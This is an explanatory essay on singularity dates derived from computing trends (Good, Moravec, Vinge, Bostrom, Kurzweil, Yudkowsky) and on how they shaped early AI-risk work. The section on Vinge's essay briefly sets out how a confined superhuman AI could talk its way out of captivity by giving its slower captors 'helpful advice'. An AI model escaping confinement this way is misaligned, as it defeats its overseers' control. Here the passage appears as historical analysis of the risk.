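# Singularity dates drawn from computing trends, and the urgency they gave early AI risk work

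## The early dates and who set them

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes change too fast or too strange for people to foresee. From the 1960s on, a handful of mathematicians, roboticists and inventors predicted the year it would happen, or the year the machines they expected to cause it would arrive. They based most of these dates on the growth of computing power. The first institute devoted to the dangers of AI grew out of the small circle that read and debated these forecasts.

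In this literature, human-level AI means a machine that matches people across the full range of intellectual work, so a program that only plays chess does not count, however well it plays. Some authors test for it with the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart. The computing trend is the steady exponential growth in the computation that a dollar buys. Its best-known part is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil proposed a broader law of accelerating returns, under which technological progress feeds on itself and so grows exponentially across one technology after another. A Fortune article on him explained that Moore's law is only one example of this.

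Exponential growth is easy to underestimate. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) told of a man who goes on holiday when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of his lake. Seven doublings later, they cover all of it. Anyone who believes that computing power grows this way, and that enough of it will produce a mind, should expect the important advances to come late and fast.

The word "singularity" has meant several things. Vernor Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) traced it to a 1950s conversation in which the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of ever faster technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history. Von Neumann seems to have had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, which he described as the point at which existing models of the world fail. Kurzweil meant a future period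 in which people merge with their technology and change irreversibly transforms human life. He thought it hard but possible to say meaningful things about what comes after. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, meant the creation of greater-than-human intelligence itself. He hoped to achieve this with a "seed AI", a program that starts out less able than a person and improves its own design until it exceeds human ability.

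Kurzweil expected machines to pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s but placed his Singularity in 2045. Vinge thought more intelligent machines would follow shortly once a machine equaled a person, so Kurzweil's forecast puts the Singularity soon after 2029 by Vinge's definition.

### Good and Moravec

An early date, and one that later writers kept returning to, came from Irving John Good, a British statistician then at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) he imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and that one a better one still. Good named the result an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people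 need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. (Kurzweil, who used the passage as an epigraph forty years later, cut it off just before that proviso.)

In 1965, Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, which had thirty-five years left. He also wanted it built soon, and opened his paper with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The wish to build such a machine soon, for humanity's sake, is thus older than the hardware curves that later writers used to predict its arrival.

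Those curves owe most to Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and his book *Mind Children* (1988). In an invented dialogue in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) summarized the book's forecast as strong AI, or roughly human-level AI, "in 2010 or thereabouts". Vinge took a different figure from the book, ten to forty years until hardware parity, the point at which computers perform as much computation as a human brain is estimated to. Forecasting strong AI requires assuming not only that hardware will be fast enough but also that someone will know how to program it.

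### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In 1983 he wrote about a coming "technological singularity" in *Omni* magazine. Ten years later he gave the idea its best-known form at VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held on 30 and 31 March 1993. He told his audience that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after that. *Whole Earth Review* printed a slightly changed version that winter.

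Vinge saw four ways that greater-than-human intelligence might arise. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. A large network, together with its users, might wake up as a single mind. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human intellect directly. The first three depend largely on better hardware, which had followed "an amazingly steady curve" for decades. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because of this trend. He included no graph or calculation, and referred readers to Moravec for the curve.

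Vinge gave specific years in response to a complaint from the writer Charles Platt, who had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like his for the last thirty years. A forecast of "within thirty years" can never be proved wrong if the period restarts each time someone repeats it. Vinge therefore wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which made his forecast checkable at both ends. The commitment was still loose, because the window ran from twelve to thirty-seven years ahead and "surprised" does not specify a probability. Elsewhere in the essay he wished that he were viewing these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty", which suggests that his private guess was nearer than the thirty years in his abstract.

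Vinge was more careful about software than his reputation might suggest. He thought it was probably foolish to hope for a human-equivalent machine before hardware matched the brain, and he expected the programming to be tricky, with many false starts. He therefore expected self-aware machines to arrive only after computers had become substantially more powerful than the brain, but he did not estimate how long after.

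Experts also disagreed about how powerful the brain is. Vinge reported on an August 1992 workshop, "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", held by the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation. Most participants accepted Moravec's estimate of ten to forty years, or 2002 to 2032. Some believed that the largest computers of the day were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people suppose, in which case computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this last group was right, there might never be a Singularity. The sign would be hardware performance levelling off in the early 2000s, because engineers could no longer automate the design work that each new generation of chips requires. Few others who set dates named an observation that would count against their forecasts.

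Vinge could describe what would follow the Singularity only by analogy. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does because they can try things out in their heads, and minds that ran such trials even faster would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. He thought human extinction was possible. Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed nanotechnology (machines that build objects atom by atom), had argued that people could safely use the results of superhuman machines confined by physical barriers or strict rules. Vinge disagreed. He compared physical confinement to being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. Over years of your own time, you would surely come up with some "helpful advice" that happened to set you free. He added that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less capable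 than its unrestricted rivals.

He thought the people who set off the singularity could still shape its initial conditions. He recommended work on intelligence amplification, meaning better teams of humans and computers, as probably an easier route than pure AI. He had hoped to show that it was also clearly safer, but admitted that he could not.

### The dates in order

Others soon followed Vinge in proposing dates. The philosopher Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, reasoned that if computing speed doubles every two years, each doubling will take half as long as the one before once the researchers responsible are themselves running on computers. In the next passage, which Papworth (2005) reproduced in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*,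 Yudkowsky used current computing speeds and the doubling time to calculate that computers would match an estimate of the brain's processing power in 2021. "But personally," he added, "I'd like to do it sooner."

Kurzweil's dates became more specific over time. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, written in the mid-to-late 1980s, he was no more specific than the first half of the twenty-first century. He gave 2029 as the date for human-level AI in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and again in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), according to the publisher's note in his *The Singularity is Nearer*. The 2005 book added the year 2045. As reconstructed in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, this is when a year's new computing capacity is a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) again put human-level AI around 2029, and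 machine intelligence far beyond the biological kind by the mid-2040s.

| Published | Author | What he predicted | When | In print by July 2000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine, "more probable than not" | Within the twentieth century | Yes |
| 1988 | Moravec | Strong AI, in Yudkowsky's summary | Around 2010 | Yes |
| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Yes |
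| 1996, revised to 2001 | Yudkowsky | Computing speed matches the brain's, and the Singularity follows | 2021 | The essay, yes; the year, probably |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Superhuman AI | Within the first third of the twenty-first century | Yes |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Human-level AI | By 2029 | Yes |
| 2005 | Kurzweil | The Singularity, in his sense | 2045 | No |

Apart from Good's, the forecasts in print by 2000 fall between 2005 and the early 2030s. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they were not fully independent. Vinge took his curve from Moravec, and everyone who used the curve had to compare it with an estimate of the brain's computing power, which was poorly understood. If that estimate was wrong, or if software lagged far behind hardware, the forecasts would tend to fail together.

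### The mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The people who felt these dates concerned them personally met through e-mail lists. The Extropians were a group of transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, and their mailing list was a main venue for talk of the Singularity. The Singularitarians came out of the same community and later had their own list, SL4. According to *Singularitarianism*, an entry by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala in the wiki of the forum LessWrong, Mark Plus coined their name. At first a Singularitarian was someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity. Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, narrowed the word to "one who acts to increase the chance of a Singularity". Someone who acts in this way wants a target date, the year by which to finish, as well as the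 forecast date that is all a spectator needs, the year in which to expect the event if nobody changes course.

Singularitarians were most often asked when the Singularity would happen. Their answers, according to Worley's *Singularitarian FAQ 1.0 (1.16)*, ranged from "now" to around 2030. Those who answered "now" held that adequate hardware already existed and only the software was missing. The earliest predictions for a hard take-off, a very rapid climb from ordinary AI to superintelligence, fell between 2005 and 2010. Most Singularitarians agreed, Worley wrote, that if 2030 passed without a Singularity, some existential disaster had probably prevented it. This is a strange way to treat a forecast, since the obvious conclusion would be that the forecasters were wrong.

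On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, then about twenty, announced a long strategy document on the Extropians list. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) proposed developing AI as open-source software, using it to start an AI industry, and founding an institute for the purpose. "Assuming we get started soon," he wrote, "the target date is 2010." He based the plan's deadline of 2005 to 2010 on expected nanotechnology, not on a computing curve. The longest subsection in the table of contents deals with what to do if nanotechnology comes first.

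The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was founded in July 2000. Yudkowsky soon marked much of the plan as obsolete, including the idea of open-source development. The organisation later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and its stated purpose also changed. The plan had called for an institution to help reach the Singularity, but *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gives the organisation's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky eventually advised readers to forget the word "Singularity", and said that the kind of Singularity he worked on had little to do with Moore's law.

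The founders already knew of Vinge's window, Moravec's 2010 and Kurzweil's 2029. Good's deadline, the end of the century, was less than six months away. The date the public now associates with the Singularity, 2045, did not appear until five years later, so it could not have influenced the founding.

A reader could accept any of these years and feel no need to rush, because getting from a hardware trend to a hurried project takes several inferences. Deriving a date from the trend requires some view of how much computation a mind needs and whether the software will be ready. The date is a deadline only if some other event will have happened by then that makes finishing later no help. A deadline is a reason to hurry only if working fast improves the outcome, and it might equally be a reason to ask for more time. In his remark about 2021, Yudkowsky goes from trend to date to haste in two sentences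 without stating a deadline.

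## How a computing trend becomes a date

Most of the forecasters who relied on the computing trend turned it into a year by the same short calculation. They estimated how much computation a human brain performs, looked up how much a fixed sum of money bought at the time, and counted the doublings between the two. The year in which the two amounts meet is the hardware parity date. As a formula:

years to parity = doubling time × log₂(brain estimate ÷ computation the money buys now)

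The base-2 logarithm of a number is how many doublings it takes to get from 1 to that number, so log₂ 8 is 3. If a $1,000 computer is one-eighth as fast as the brain, and computers at that price double in speed every two years, they will match the brain after three doublings, or six years.

The formula leaves out software, and the authors differed far more about when the programs would be ready than about the arithmetic.

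### Moravec and the retina

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) set out the whole calculation. People debating the Singularity heard of it quickly. Bostrom told the Extropians' mailing list about the paper on 23 March 1998, in *ANNOUNCEMENT*.

Moravec began with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understand it well and robot vision programs do a similar job. A human retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, and repeats this about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes 100 × 1,000,000 × 10 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so Moravec estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions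 per second.

By Moravec's count, an AI program in 1998 could draw on about 500 MIPS. The brain estimate is 200,000 times larger, a gap of 17.6 doublings, so the date of parity depends on the doubling time. Moravec reported that computers had doubled in capacity every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. At 12 months per doubling, parity comes in about 2016. At 18 months it comes in 2024, and at two years in 2033. Moravec himself expected brain-equivalent home computers before 2030, a more cautious forecast than his fastest growth rate implied.

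The multiplier of 100,000 is a weak point. Moravec based it on size, but he also estimated that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain about 100 billion. Scaling by neuron count would multiply the retina's 1,000 MIPS by only 1,000, which would reduce the brain estimate to a hundredth of his figure. Evidence from the retina alone is not enough to determine which multiplier is right.

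Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was 1/30 efficient at chess, and he took the match as support for his figure. But he had no measurement of Kasparov's efficiency, and 1/30 is the number that makes the two estimates agree. An efficiency of 1/3,000 would have implied a brain about a hundred times more powerful than he had estimated.

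The date also depends on how much the forecaster assumes someone will spend on a machine. The best supercomputers of 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He expected their successors to be more than powerful enough within a decade. But he doubted that anyone would devote a $20 million machine to imitating one person when "millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available", so he based his date on when the price would fall to about $1,000. Going from $20 million to $1,000 takes about 14 doublings of computing power per dollar, which is 14 years at his fastest rate and 29 at his slowest. This explains much of the gap between his two best-known dates, because his 1988 book gave 2010 for supercomputers and the 1998 paper gave the 2020s for cheap machines.

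Moravec (1998) thought that software would largely follow hardware. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he wrote that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power". When common computers reached 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text, using rules that programmers had written by hand. Past 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. He also attributed AI's long disappointment to limited computing power. From 1960 to 1990, researchers worked with about 1 MIPS because their budgets shrank as fast as computers got cheaper.

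This record shows AI improving when researchers got faster machines, but it covers narrow tasks, and the largest machine in it had a tiny fraction of the power Moravec thought a mind would need. Moravec himself seems to have allowed for some delay, since he expected machines to match people at the hardest skills, such as movement and social interaction, within about half a century, roughly twenty years after his hardware date.

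### How far a wrong input moves the date

Because the formula takes a logarithm, a large error in the brain estimate moves the date only modestly. A tenfold error is about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10), so it shifts parity by 3.3 years if computing doubles every year and by 6.6 years if it doubles every two. Bostrom put the effect at three to five years, which fits his doubling times of 12 and 18 months.

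In his 2005 book, Kurzweil wrote that if his estimate of the brain's computing capacity was a thousand times too low, the Singularity would come only about eight years later. A billionfold underestimate would delay it by about twenty-one years. These figures imply that computing power doubles every eight to ten months. If it doubled every two years, the thousandfold error would delay the Singularity by twenty years.

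An error in the doubling time does more damage, because it stretches every doubling still to come. In Moravec's example, going from one year to two delays parity by 17.6 years. At a one-year doubling, the brain estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 200,000 to do the same. Starting from 500 MIPS in 1998, the brain estimates in circulation at the time or soon after lead to these years:

| Brain estimate, operations per second | Source of the estimate | Doubling every 12 months | Every 18 months | Every 24 months |
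|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | Moravec, from the retina | 2016 | 2024 | 2033 |
| 10¹⁶ | Kurzweil's working figure | 2022 | 2034 | 2047 |
| 10¹⁷ | Bostrom's upper figure | 2026 | 2039 | 2053 |
| 10¹⁹ | Kurzweil, simulating each neuron in detail | 2032 | 2049 | 2066 |

The dates span fifty years, even though every one of them assumes steady exponential growth and says nothing about software.

The growth might also stop. Papworth compared Yudkowsky's date to an old joke that the number of Elvis impersonators had risen from 170 to 85,000, and at that rate they would make up a third of the world's population by 2019. Moravec used the history of computing to argue that its growth would continue. In the mid-1970s, experienced engineers explained in detail why chips were about to hit their limits, but progress then sped up because research laboratories already had solutions. When similar warnings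 appeared in 1996, he expected the same outcome. His argument has some force, since chipmakers had a motive to keep improving chips and a stock of untried ideas, but getting past one predicted limit is weak evidence that the growth would last another thirty years.

### Bostrom's range

Bostrom's 1998 paper was more careful about uncertainty. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ operations per second as a lower figure and calculated an upper one from 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (the connections between neurons) that each pass about 100 signals a second, at about 5 bits per signal. He rounded the product to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because many neurons fire together only to make their signal detectable above the noise.

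Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second. Speed had to double six times to reach the lower figure and sixteen times to reach the upper one. Using doubling times of 12 and 18 months, he dated the lower figure to between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one to between 2015 and 2024. These dates are for the world's fastest machine, and he allowed up to ten more years for AI laboratories to get one like it.

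Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power more than about fifteen years ahead, or past roughly 2012. Later forecasts would have to rely on what is physically possible, which doesn't determine when someone will build it. His upper dates all fall beyond that limit, so by his own reasoning they deserve less confidence than the lower ones.

The upper figure was also uncertain. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom described Blue Brain, a Swiss project with IBM to simulate brain tissue in fine detail. Simulating a whole brain this way would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, two hundred times his 1998 figure. If that detail matters, computing power would have to double nearly eight more times. Bostrom suspected that most of it does not matter, and that a much simpler model of each neuron would be enough.

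### Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045

For his 2005 book, Kurzweil collected estimates based on several parts of the brain. Moravec's estimate from the retina was again about 10¹⁴ calculations per second for the whole brain. The engineer Lloyd Watts and his colleagues simulated human hearing and needed 10¹¹ calculations per second to locate sounds as well as a person does. The regions responsible hold at least 0.1 percent of the brain's neurons, which also suggests about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10⁸, which scales up to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

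Kurzweil saw the agreement as confirmation and adopted 10¹⁶ to be on the safe side. But the three estimates share their main assumptions. Each is based on the computation needed to reproduce what a region does, which is less than simulating its individual cells might require, and each scales up from a small region with a specialised job. If abstract thought takes far more computation per neuron than locating a sound, all three estimates are too low.

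Personal computers in 2005 performed a little over 10⁹ calculations per second. On Kurzweil's growth chart, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by 2025. He moved that date up to around 2020 because specialised chips could do repetitive work a thousand times more cheaply and at least 99 percent of the computing power connected to the Internet lay idle. He then added about a decade for the software, which put human-level AI at about 2030 or, as he usually put it, the end of the 2020s.

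Kurzweil's 2029 date comes only partly from the computing trend. He subtracted five years for better use of hardware and added ten for software, both round numbers. If he had used 10¹⁴, which two of his three examples supported, hardware parity would have come about five years sooner at his growth rate. Whether the 2029 date would also have moved depends on whether the ten years for software start when the hardware arrives or neuroscience progresses independently of it.

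Kurzweil gave the date as 2029 in 1999, 2005 and 2024. In that time the price of computation, knowledge of the brain and the methods of AI all changed a great deal. A date recalculated from these inputs would normally shift by a few years. Everything may have run on schedule, or the errors may have cancelled out. The unchanged date also fits a simpler explanation, that the hardware calculations supported 2029 but never determined it.

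The year 2045 comes from a separate calculation, which AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, reconstructed from the book. Kurzweil expected that in the early 2030s $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computation. That is a billion purchases of $1,000, so each year's new computers would perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ each. Kurzweil did not consider this the Singularity, because human intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly. He calculated that by the mid-2040s $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's production would then be 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

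The multiplication is correct, but it assumes very fast growth. The computing that $1,000 buys would have to double thirty times in thirteen years, or about every five months, to grow from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045. Kurzweil also gave a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, which counts specialised chips and idle computers. From that starting point, it would have to double about every eight months. If it instead doubled once a year from 10¹⁷ in 2032, it would reach 10²⁶ in about 2062.

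Kurzweil expected such speed because of the law he proposed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He complained there that most forecasters hold an "intuitive linear" view of progress, when history supports an exponential one. He expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly twenty thousand years of progress at the then-current rate. In computing, he pointed to five successive technologies, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, each of which took over as the one before it reached its limits. Moravec's doubling times, which shrank from 24 months to 12, support Kurzweil's view up to 1998. The 2045 date requires them to keep shrinking for another half century.

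AI Impacts also questioned the threshold. It is hard to see why the Singularity should require machines to outdo humanity by a factor of a billion, or why matching all of humanity every year in the early 2030s would not be disruptive enough. A threshold of a million would make the date roughly four to seven years earlier. AI Impacts suggested that the threshold of a billion might make more sense as an upper bound, the point by which something disruptive should already have happened.

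### Yudkowsky's shrinking intervals

Yudkowsky considered what happens after parity, when AIs take over the research that makes computers faster. In his scenario, the first doubling in speed takes two years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before.

The intervals add up to a finite total:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After ten doublings, the AIs think about a thousand times faster than at the start, and a day and a half of the four years remains. After twenty, two minutes remain. In theory, infinitely many doublings fit into the four years, so parity in 2021 would lead to a Singularity in 2025. Kurzweil's Singularity has no such point of infinity. *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006) compares it to the event horizon of a black hole, where densities are finite but large enough to make it difficult to see past the horizon from outside.

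The series assumes that chip progress speeds up in proportion to the researchers' speed. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky considered the related question of how much slower Moore's law would run if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, and how much faster if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they could not copy the design. He could not say for certain, since he did not work at Intel, but he thought anyone who expected progress to fall to its 1998 level would be "way off base". He was equally sceptical that the 2018 machines would make progress ten times faster.

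This is not a retraction, because the engineers in his example get better tools but still think at human speed, whereas the AIs in the series think faster. But the example does suggest that computing power was only one of several things that set the pace at Intel. Factories take time to build and silicon takes time to process, however quickly the designers think.

Even a small fixed delay in each doubling means that speed never becomes infinite. If every doubling includes six months of physical work that faster thinking can't shorten, the time spent thinking still shrinks towards zero, but no doubling can take less than six months. Starting with a doubling that takes two years, ten doublings then take about eight years instead of just under four. Growth settles into a doubling every six months, which is still very fast by historical standards.

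Another doubt is that each doubling may take more work than the last. In 1998 Bostrom noted that a new chip took about 400 engineers, that a modern factory could cost more than $2 billion, and that both figures had grown. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of chips had come to take more than eighteen times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

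The eighteenfold rise in the work needed to double chips lengthens Yudkowsky's series only slightly, though it is often said to rule out an intelligence explosion. Chips doubled about twenty times over the period, so each doubling took roughly 15 percent more work than the one before. Researchers whose speed doubles each time would still finish each doubling sooner than the last, and the series would add up to about 4.7 years instead of 4. The intervals would stop shrinking only if the work at least doubled each time, which might happen as engineers approach physical limits but does not appear in the historical figures. The fixed delays are a more serious problem for the series.

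### What no graph shows

The main objection to all these dates is that the arrival of human-level AI depends on more than hardware. Vinge had allowed for a delay in software without estimating it. In his 2021 essay on biology-inspired timelines, Yudkowsky raised the objection against Moravec's forecast of 2010. He treated the arrival of AI as the product of three factors: the availability of computing power, which appears steady on a graph; progress in understanding thought and algorithms, which is much harder to measure; and the computing power a mind requires at a given level of understanding, which almost nobody knows. He argued that ignorance of any one of the three is enough to invalidate the prediction.

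The brain estimate in the formula is really a variable, because the computation needed depends on the design. A brain shows that its own design works with a brain's worth of computation. A cruder design might need a million times more, and a better one might need less. The amount needed falls as programmers' understanding improves, but no one has plotted how fast. The parity date is the year in which the hardware would be sufficient for someone who understood intelligence well enough to match the brain's design, and there is no particular reason why people should reach that understanding in the same year.

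Bostrom argued that the brain's software might be simpler than it looks. He cited an experiment in which researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, and the region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age use their visual cortex to read Braille. If one part of the cortex can learn to do what another normally does, the cortex may rely on a few general learning rules, and scientists would need to discover only those. He guessed, wildly by his own account, that this would take "something like fifteen years", or until about 2012. He said he would be wrong if the brain depended on a vast amount of inborn wiring, with a separate and complicated design for each ability.

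Kurzweil claimed that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially too. According to AI Impacts, he held that brain-scanning resolution was doubling every year, that databases of scans were doubling about as fast, and that working models of brain regions followed closely behind the data. He therefore expected the software to be ready soon after the hardware. Kurzweil accepted that hardware was "necessary but not sufficient", so he and his critics disagreed about how fast understanding grows.

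In a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed Ray Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity by 2045. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, he argued that human-level AI needs software that could come only from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, a way to duplicate brains, or the creation of something equivalent from scratch. He argued that gaining a detailed understanding by 2045 would require a massive acceleration of science, and he saw no sign of one.

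Kurzweil (2011) replied in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen and his co-author Mark Greaves had apparently not read the 2005 book, since they cited only a 2001 essay and ignored the book's arguments. The complaint is fair because the book does contain an argument about software, but that argument has a gap at the point Allen attacked. More detailed brain scans can help researchers understand the brain, but doubling the detail need not double the understanding. AI Impacts observed that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so his argument shows at most that software will improve quickly, not whether it will be ready by 2029.

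Computer chess is one of the few fields where inputs can be compared with results. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plotted the Elo ratings of chess programs over more than thirty years. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64 percent of the time. Computing power and the performance of the algorithms both grew exponentially over the period, but the ratings rose in a nearly straight line. If understanding the brain follows the same pattern, exponentially better scanners might bring only steady progress.

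Part of the straightness, however, comes from the scale. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten, so a straight line in Elo is an exponential in odds. Steady linear progress also still reaches the human level eventually, as it did in chess in 1997. The chess record is therefore a better argument against a sudden explosion after machines match humans than against human-level AI arriving on a predictable date. Predicting that date also requires a scale that measures both machines and humans, and Kurzweil and Allen had no such scale for general intelligence.

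Bostrom kept adding postscripts to his paper. In October 2005 he reported that IBM's Blue Gene/L had exceeded Moravec's estimate of the brain's processing power, and that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred. Hardware parity, on the most quoted estimate, could therefore pass without any visible effect. This does not refute Moravec, who had predicted that nobody would devote a supercomputer to the problem. In March 2008 Bostrom explained that he had chosen the word "case" deliberately in making the case for superintelligence by 2033, because one could also make a case against it. All things considered, he gave it less than a 50 percent chance.

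## How a date became a deadline

Nobody has to act on a forecast. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) mentioned that friends had begun asking him whether events were on schedule. He in effect said yes, and kept the window of 2005 to 2030 that he had set in 1993. If 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence, his forecast will have been wrong, but nobody will be worse off because of it.

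A date is a deadline only if something is lost by missing it. An apple grower may expect the fruit to ripen in late September, but the deadline for picking is the first hard frost, which ruins any apples still on the trees. Studying the apples won't reveal when the frost will come. Similarly, a graph of computing power can't provide a deadline for building AI, however good the graph is. To set one, someone has to name a different event, estimate when it will happen, and explain why AI would be no help afterwards.

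On 27 June 1999, Yudkowsky told the Extropians' list that Singularitarians see goals where futurists see possibilities. He had just begun a document called "The Path to Singularity", which by January 2000 had become *The Plan to Singularity*. In it he described the plan as an "interventionist timeline", meaning an account of how to change the future rather than a projection of it. He chose 2010 as "the probable deadline for beating other, more destructive technologies into play", not as the year AI was most likely to arrive.

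### CRNS time

In "Navigation", an appendix to the plan, Yudkowsky measured how near each technology was in what he called CRNS time, for "Current Rate No Singularity". A technology's CRNS date is the year it would arrive if work on it continued at the current pace, without a special effort or help from any of the other technologies. For example, the dates for AI and for uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer, assume no computers built with nanotechnology.

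| Technology | CRNS date |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Even odds by 2012, later revised to 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link a mind to a computer | 2020 |
| People whose brains were enhanced in childhood start to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading | 2040 |
| Uploading for everyone | 2060 |

The target for AI comes from comparing two of these dates. At the current rate, nanotechnology would arrive in about 2010 and AI in about 2020. Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to lead to a war that could kill everyone, and he looked to a superhuman intelligence to prevent it. He did not believe he could hold nanotechnology back. Five months before the plan, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in an e-mail exchange, *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, that he could discourage only the people he had influence over,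 who were probably the best ones to have nanotechnology. He could therefore hope to change only AI's date, and AI had to arrive about ten years sooner. That made 2010 the target, and 2005 a better one in case nanotechnology came early.

Yudkowsky ruled out the alternatives by the same comparison. Uploading was thirty years behind nanotechnology, and he considered it much harder to speed up. Vinge had recommended amplifying human intelligence, but Yudkowsky rejected that in a message of 5 April 1999 because he was "in a bigger hurry". Any major enhancement would have to start in infancy, and the children would then need time to grow up.

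On 1 September 1999 Yudkowsky gave the first transhuman AI and the desktop quantum computer the same CRNS date, 2020. But he argued that speeding up quantum computing took a large and expensive laboratory, whereas speeding up AI took only a desktop computer, a compiler and an excellent mind. The low cost of starting work on AI does not show that the work would bring AI forward by ten years, and a shortage of excellent minds might hold a project back as much as a shortage of laboratories.

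On Yudkowsky's own numbers, 2010 was the midpoint of a wide range of possible dates. He first gave nanotechnology a 95 percent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65 percent chance between 2007 and 2015, and even odds by 2012. He later revised the even-odds year to 2010. If the whole curve moved two years earlier, and the remaining probability falls equally on both sides, nanotechnology would have about a one-in-six chance of arriving before 2005, an even chance before 2010, and more than a 97 percent chance before 2018. A project that finished in 2005 would then probably be in time, while one that finished on target in 2010 would have an even chance of being too late.

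### Where the numbers came from

Yudkowsky admitted in the plan that he had not explained where his CRNS numbers came from, and said he might do so on a separate page someday. His e-mails give part of the explanation.

When a member of the Extropians' list asked where the 2020 date for AI came from, Yudkowsky replied on 1 September 1999 that it was how long he thought AI researchers would take "to think their way out of a cardboard box" if he was not running things. The date reflected his judgement of other researchers' competence. It was a year earlier than the 2021 date he got from the computing trend, but he did not cite that trend in his answer.

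The 2040 date for uploading was less well sourced. Yudkowsky remembered a paper by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle as giving 2040 for a Manhattan Project to upload one person. A list member who signed as den Otter looked up the paper and found no such statement. Merkle had written that scientists could map the structure of a human brain with about a billion dollars and the technology of the next ten to twenty years. Yudkowsky conceded the point but said he did recall an estimate of 2040 from somewhere. The error matters little to the plan, since on any of these figures uploading would have come well after a 2010 deadline.

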